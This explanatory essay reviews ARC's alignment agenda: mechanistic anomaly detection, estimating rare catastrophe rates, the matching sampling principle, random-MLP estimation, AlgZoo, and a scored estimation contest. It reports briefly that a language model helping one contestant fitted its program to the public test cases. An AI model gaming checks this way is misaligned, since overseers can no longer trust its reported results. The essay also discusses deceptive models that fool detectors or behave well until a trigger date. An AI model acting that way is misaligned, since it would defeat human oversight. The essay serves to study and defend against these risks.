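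**Mechanistic anomaly detection** would use explanations like these to do the reporter's job. Suppose researchers can explain why the predictor kept showing a diamond on screen during training, and the explanation depends on the diamond really being there. When the AI proposes a new plan, they check whether the same explanation still accounts for the picture. If the picture comes from a hacked camera, the explanation fails, and they can reject the plan without translating any of the AI's concepts. ARC researcher Mike Winer thinks this would solve both deceptive alignment (a model that only pretends to be aligned) and reward hacking. But he wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody had turned the idea into a precise conjecture, and that it was mostly on hold.

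Explanations might also help people estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a simple plan in which developers build a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless, search for inputs that set off the detector, and train the model to set it off less often. A clever model might fool the detector, which ARC treats as a separate problem. But even a perfect detector is little help if catastrophes are so rare that nobody samples one.

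Knowing how the system works can make the probability of rare events much easier to estimate. Suppose the detector goes off only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ random runs to see the detector go off once. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

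Real networks won't be this simple. ARC expects an explanation of one to be as large as the network and possibly just as unreadable, so it wants an algorithm, rather than a person, to use it. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano applied this idea to a chess program. An explanation should let a computer predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. If the program deliberately played badly in some positions, the predicted win rate would drop for those positions.

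### Averaging a billion plus and minus signs

Winer explains the difference between sampling and a mechanistic estimate with an example from number theory. Let λ(i) be +1 if the number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeats. So λ(10) is +1, because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) is −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate the average of λ over all the numbers up to 2³⁰, which is a little over a billion:

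S = (1 / 2³⁰) × (λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(2³⁰)).

Suppose there is time to check only 1,000 numbers, chosen at random, and that 520 of them give +1 and 480 give −1. (These counts are invented.) The two methods use the same 1,000 results differently:

| | Sampling | Mechanistic estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of the values checked | 40 | 40 |
| Assumed average of the 1,073,740,824 others | 0.04, like the ones checked | 0 |
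| Total to divide by | 1,000 | 1,073,741,824 |
| Estimate of S | 0.04 | about 0.00000004 |

Sampling divides by 1,000 because it treats the checked numbers as representative of the rest. The mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the value at one number gives no information about the value at another. Checking a number therefore determines one of the 2³⁰ terms and leaves the estimates of the others unchanged. The mechanistic estimate can use randomly chosen numbers, as long as it doesn't rely on the unchecked ones resembling them.

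The mechanistic estimate is far more accurate here. If the signs behave like coin flips, their total will usually be within a few multiples of 2¹⁵ of zero, so S will be around 0.00003 in size. An estimate close to zero is off by about that much, whereas an estimate from a sample of 1,000 is typically off by about 0.03, a thousand times more.

Both of the estimate's assumptions could have been wrong. Mathematicians have proved one of them, that +1 and −1 are equally common in the long run. Winer wrote that the other, that the values are unrelated, was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The hypothesis would only limit the size of the total, not show that the values are unrelated, but the estimate depends only on the total.

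The same method can fail badly. If a function is +1 everywhere and nobody has noticed why, checking 1,000 numbers gives a mechanistic estimate of about one in a million, while sampling gives the correct answer, 1. ARC is betting that a pattern this strong always has a reason that someone can state briefly enough to give to the estimator.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC turned this bet into a conjecture, the **matching sampling principle**. If someone runs a network on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the results, the expected squared error is ε² × V, where V is the variance of the network's output. With ε = 0.01, for instance, that means 10,000 runs. According to the conjecture, there is an estimator that, when given a short explanation of the network,

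- takes no longer than those runs, up to a constant factor,
- has a squared error no larger than ε² × V, and
- is mechanistic.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closed it by giving the network an extra input, called the context. The estimator must now do well on average over randomly chosen contexts, and a short explanation can't list the answer for each one.

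The principle requires estimators only to match sampling, because some behaviour has no explanation. Suppose a network's yes-or-no output is a randomly chosen function of ten of its hundred input bits. An explanation can identify the ten bits, but the estimator still has to try all 1,024 combinations to find the exact rate of yes outputs. If that rate is 49 percent, sampling needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish it from 50 percent. With time for only 512 runs, the two methods do about equally well. ARC expects larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

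ARC works with several versions of the principle, which differ in how many networks they cover:

| Version | Which networks it covers | Where the explanation comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average case | Networks with random weights, on average | None needed in the cases solved so far |
| Main version | Every possible setting of the weights | The best short explanation that exists |
| "Train and explain" | Whatever a given training method produces, on average over its random choices | A second program that watches the training and takes about as long |

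Developers would need the "train and explain" version, because they can't use an explanation that exists but nobody can find. This version could double the cost of training. ARC calls that a small price for avoiding catastrophe, though by Christiano's definition a competitive method should cost only a little more than the unaligned one.

### Networks with random weights

ARC has had its clearest success so far with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then sets any negative results to zero. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports an algorithm that estimates such a network's average output without running the network.

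The algorithm works out how the numbers in each layer are distributed, given the distribution in the layer before. For example, if a neuron's input follows a standard bell curve, setting the negative values to zero gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The algorithm passes averages like this forward, along with the correlations between pairs of neurons and the relationships among three or more. Statisticians call these quantities cumulants, so ARC calls the method cumulant propagation.

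For a network n neurons wide, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² and the new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². For any given depth, the new algorithm is therefore faster once the network is wide enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers, each 256 neurons wide, ARC's best algorithms outperformed sampling over a huge range of amounts of computation and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as much arithmetic. They did even better on rare events. With enough computation for N samples, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30 percent, whereas sampling would usually produce no examples of such events.

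The algorithm gets worse as networks get deeper, and it often takes longer than sampling on real hardware because ARC didn't try to optimise it. It also relies on the weights being random. Training can create complicated relationships that the algorithm doesn't account for, so it would need an explanation that specifies which ones to track. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

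ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* gives similar results for the volume where randomly placed half-spaces overlap, the number of solutions to random logic puzzles, and the permanent of a random matrix, a quantity similar to the determinant.

### Tiny networks that nobody can explain

Even extremely small trained networks are difficult to explain. *AlgZoo* describes a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, which ARC released in January 2026. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a list of numbers and find the position of the second largest.

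| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly understood, with no good estimate of its accuracy |

The smallest network gives each position a score, and the difference between the two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the numbers on the list. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ vary between regions of inputs. In most regions, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients need to be equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹. The network therefore fails only when the two numbers are almost the same, which happens in about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹ lists, or 1 in 13,000. Learning this by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

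ARC worked out what several neurons do in the 432-parameter network. One keeps track of the largest number seen so far, leaving out the most recent. The researchers used this idea to build by hand a somewhat larger network that is 99 percent accurate. But most of the neurons in the trained network are tangled together, and ARC couldn't turn its partial understanding into an estimate of how often that network is right. ARC would consider an estimate as good as one from sampling a major breakthrough, even though a trillion-parameter model would be more than two billion times as large as this network.

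Christiano said in the discussion under *Returning to ARC* that explaining these networks would be "a huge milestone". A commenter replied that their unpublished tool had already computed the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights, and that the result matched a sampled figure to six digits. But a sample of a million lists would normally differ from the true accuracy by about 0.0002, so such a close match suggests that both figures came from the same lists. If so, the result wouldn't pass ARC's test.

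### A contest scored by a program

In its 2022 contest, ARC read 197 written proposals and argued with some entrants about whether a counterexample worked. Its 2026 contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, requires much less reading and debate. According to ARC's announcement, contestants write programs that estimate the average outputs of random MLPs within a fixed computing budget. The most accurate program wins, and programs can use any method, including sampling.

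The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, although ARC had strongly expected them to be mechanistic. *A technique census of Phase 1*, in which participants surveyed the entries, lists methods like cumulant propagation as no longer competitive. The networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and ARC already knew that its methods broke down as depth grew.

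For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, to give cumulant methods a better chance. The budget still allows roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of each network. Changing the networks is a sensible way to get better mechanistic algorithms, but it makes the contest a less neutral test of ARC's conjecture. If mechanistic methods win Phase 2, that will confirm that they work on wide networks, as ARC's paper had already shown. Submissions closed on 17 October, and a participant expected the winners to be announced on 15 November.

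A scored contest also invites cheating, and ARC warned from the start that contestants could hack its tool for counting arithmetic. Phase 2 bans any computation the tool can't detect, and software, AI agents and finally people check suspicious entries. ARC also set aside $30,000 of the prize money for methods that improve its understanding. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say that ARC will award this money at its own discretion and is less interested in opaque code optimised by a language model.

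### What remains of the worst-case standard

The old rule is easiest to recognise in Winer's account of what "mechanistic" means. ARC has no formal definition, so he gives a series of things that researchers must never assume:

- that a model's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs
- that two neurons are correlated because they were correlated on 100 samples
- that an extremely complicated object built from the model will behave, on average, as it did on 100 samples

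In practice, most of these assumptions would be true. ARC bans them because a deceptive model could make any of them false, just as the breaker could describe a model that behaves well until 2032. Winer adds that looking at small pieces isn't enough to be safe, because neurons that can't be deceptive individually can still interact in deceptive ways. He therefore wants pieces that are simple and can't "conspire" with one another.

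The threat of obfuscation had an even larger effect on ARC's plans. If somebody scrambled a network's weights with indistinguishability obfuscation, the extreme example from the 2022 contest, no analysis of the finished network would explain it. Most cryptographers think this kind of scrambling is possible for any program, and it counts as a counterexample whether or not ordinary training would do this. ARC's answer is to watch the training and record each new piece of structure as it forms.

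Watching a network's training can help explain its output. Suppose training consists of trying 1,000 random networks and keeping the one with the highest average output. That network's average will usually be more than three standard deviations above the mean, and nothing in its weights explains why, but someone who watched the search knows it was the highest of 1,000 random tries.

ARC also still requires methods to be competitive. Christiano said ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

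In other ways ARC has become less strict. It now counts an algorithm as a success if it works *on average* over random networks. Under the 2021 rule, a breaker could have rejected that algorithm by naming one network on which it fails. Winer hopes to get from average cases back to worst cases by treating a strange set of weights as a typical draw from a different, more structured distribution. ARC has already found that one version of this idea has trouble with a model that begins by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse. ARC still looks for counterexamples, but finding one no longer stops it from publishing the partial result and building on it.

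ARC also allows sampling where nothing is trying to fool anyone. Analysing a chatbot can't show how often people ask it for help with homework, so somebody has to collect data. Winer thinks this is safe because nothing has optimised the outside world to look good to people, as training has done to the model's weights. Shlegeris drew a similar distinction between an AI that searches for its overseers' mistakes and a process that doesn't.

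Mechanistic estimates can still help once the data is in. Suppose x follows a bell curve with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, and researchers want the average of x². They could square each of T samples and average the results. But they could also estimate the mean from the samples and use the formula

average of x² = mean² + 1.

If the true mean is 1, the same data gives an expected squared error of about 6/T the first way and 4/T using the formula.

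The biggest change is what counts as success for an aligned model. Winer describes the plan as estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe and training it until the estimate is "acceptably small". This judges the model by its failure rate, as the reliability standard does. ARC now demands worst-case guarantees from the method of measuring the model instead of from the model itself. The estimate has to be accurate even if the model is built to deceive, but the estimated rate can be small instead of zero.

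I think this is a better place for the demand, because it addresses Shlegeris's complaint that the game didn't account for how likely a failure is. It also means ARC's partial results might be useful. ARC says it aims to explain everything about a model because of its worst-case methodology, but that even partial success could bring practical benefits, such as better estimates of rare failures.

### Where ideas are still scarce

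David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, published a series of posts examining obstacles in ARC's agenda, and ARC recommended it on its own blog. The posts came out before most of the work on matching sampling, and Winer says they leave out much of what ARC now considers central. His own overview describes plenty of obstacles too. The last column of this table is my reading of what each part of the plan needs most:

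| Part of the plan | Winer's description | What it seems to need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimators for new kinds of random network | "Extremely parallelizable", and easy to share among academics | Labour |
| Finding structure in trained networks | Many "half-baked thoughts", and no non-trivial problem fully understood | Ideas |
| Handling real-world data | A set of specific technical questions that ARC hasn't got around to | Labour from people who know ARC's work well |
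| Deciding what the AI should be aligned to | The most neglected part, which few people have the background to work on | Ideas and specialists |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Nobody can explain how it would work | Ideas |

So ARC is now short of ideas in only some parts of its work. One researcher can extend the MLP results to transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, while another tries a system from physics. Both can check their answers against sampling. In terms of the earlier model of strict and lenient groups, many people can propose and test ideas at once without waiting for ARC to judge them. But the whole plan depends on finding structure in trained networks, and more labour won't help much there until someone knows better what to look for. Winer says that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

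AI could do much of the work. ARC is hiring an automation lead to build better tools for its researchers and automate its work as quickly as possible, and it encouraged contestants to use language models. One Phase 1 contestant had them do almost all the research, including coming up with ideas and running experiments. The write-up lists 69 directions that didn't work, each with the measurement that ruled it out. In effect, the models played both builder and breaker. They needed supervision, since the contestant caught one fitting its program to the public test cases.

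Much of ARC's agenda is still too loosely defined for this kind of help. AI could try to prove that a particular algorithm beats sampling on a particular kind of network, but it can't yet prove or refute the matching sampling principle, because nobody has exactly defined "mechanistic", a word the principle uses. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between research whose results people can check and conceptual research, where they have much less to check against. ARC's work since 2025 has moved many of its questions into the first group, which should make them easier to hand to AI.

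Christiano warned in *Returning to ARC* that AI strategy and conceptual research may remain "slop", optimised to look good in the short term. He also worried that people wouldn't understand AI's solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to trust them.

### Christiano's odds

Christiano published *Returning to ARC* in the summer of 2026, shortly before joining the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. He presented ARC as the best single backup plan in case existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He put the chance of such a breakdown at 20–30 percent. The plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he considered very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he considered less likely than not.

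Overall, he gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent. If all of that reduction came from the 10 percent of cases in which ARC succeeds, the risk would fall by an average of 4 percentage points in those cases. He thinks this would be an exceptional impact for a small organisation, and that several similar long-shot efforts could reduce the risk a lot.

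Christiano doubts that researchers would learn much if ARC waited for existing methods to fail and then studied the failures. He thinks a model that hacks a website to earn reward and one that tries to take over a government could fail for the same reason, and the second would just be more capable. He also expects the months or years before superhuman AI to be chaotic, with people too busy with immediate threats to start an ambitious new project.

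There may not be much time for alignment research. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4 percent risk of catastrophic loss of control within a year and 15 percent within three years. He thought AI might be able to do all AI research by itself in several months to several years.

This bet could fail visibly and soon, unlike the search for a worst-case solution to ELK. Christiano thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, or by about the summer of 2027. As of mid-November 2026, the newest post on ARC's blog was Winer's overview, and ARC had not announced a good estimate for the 432-parameter network.

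Christiano has also changed his mind about what the rest of the field should do. He says an alignment essay he wrote in 2016 focused too much on inventing new methods, partly because of its scope and partly because he underrated scientific understanding. He now thinks the large majority of alignment work should build that understanding, with "a bit of effort" going to the most promising new methods.
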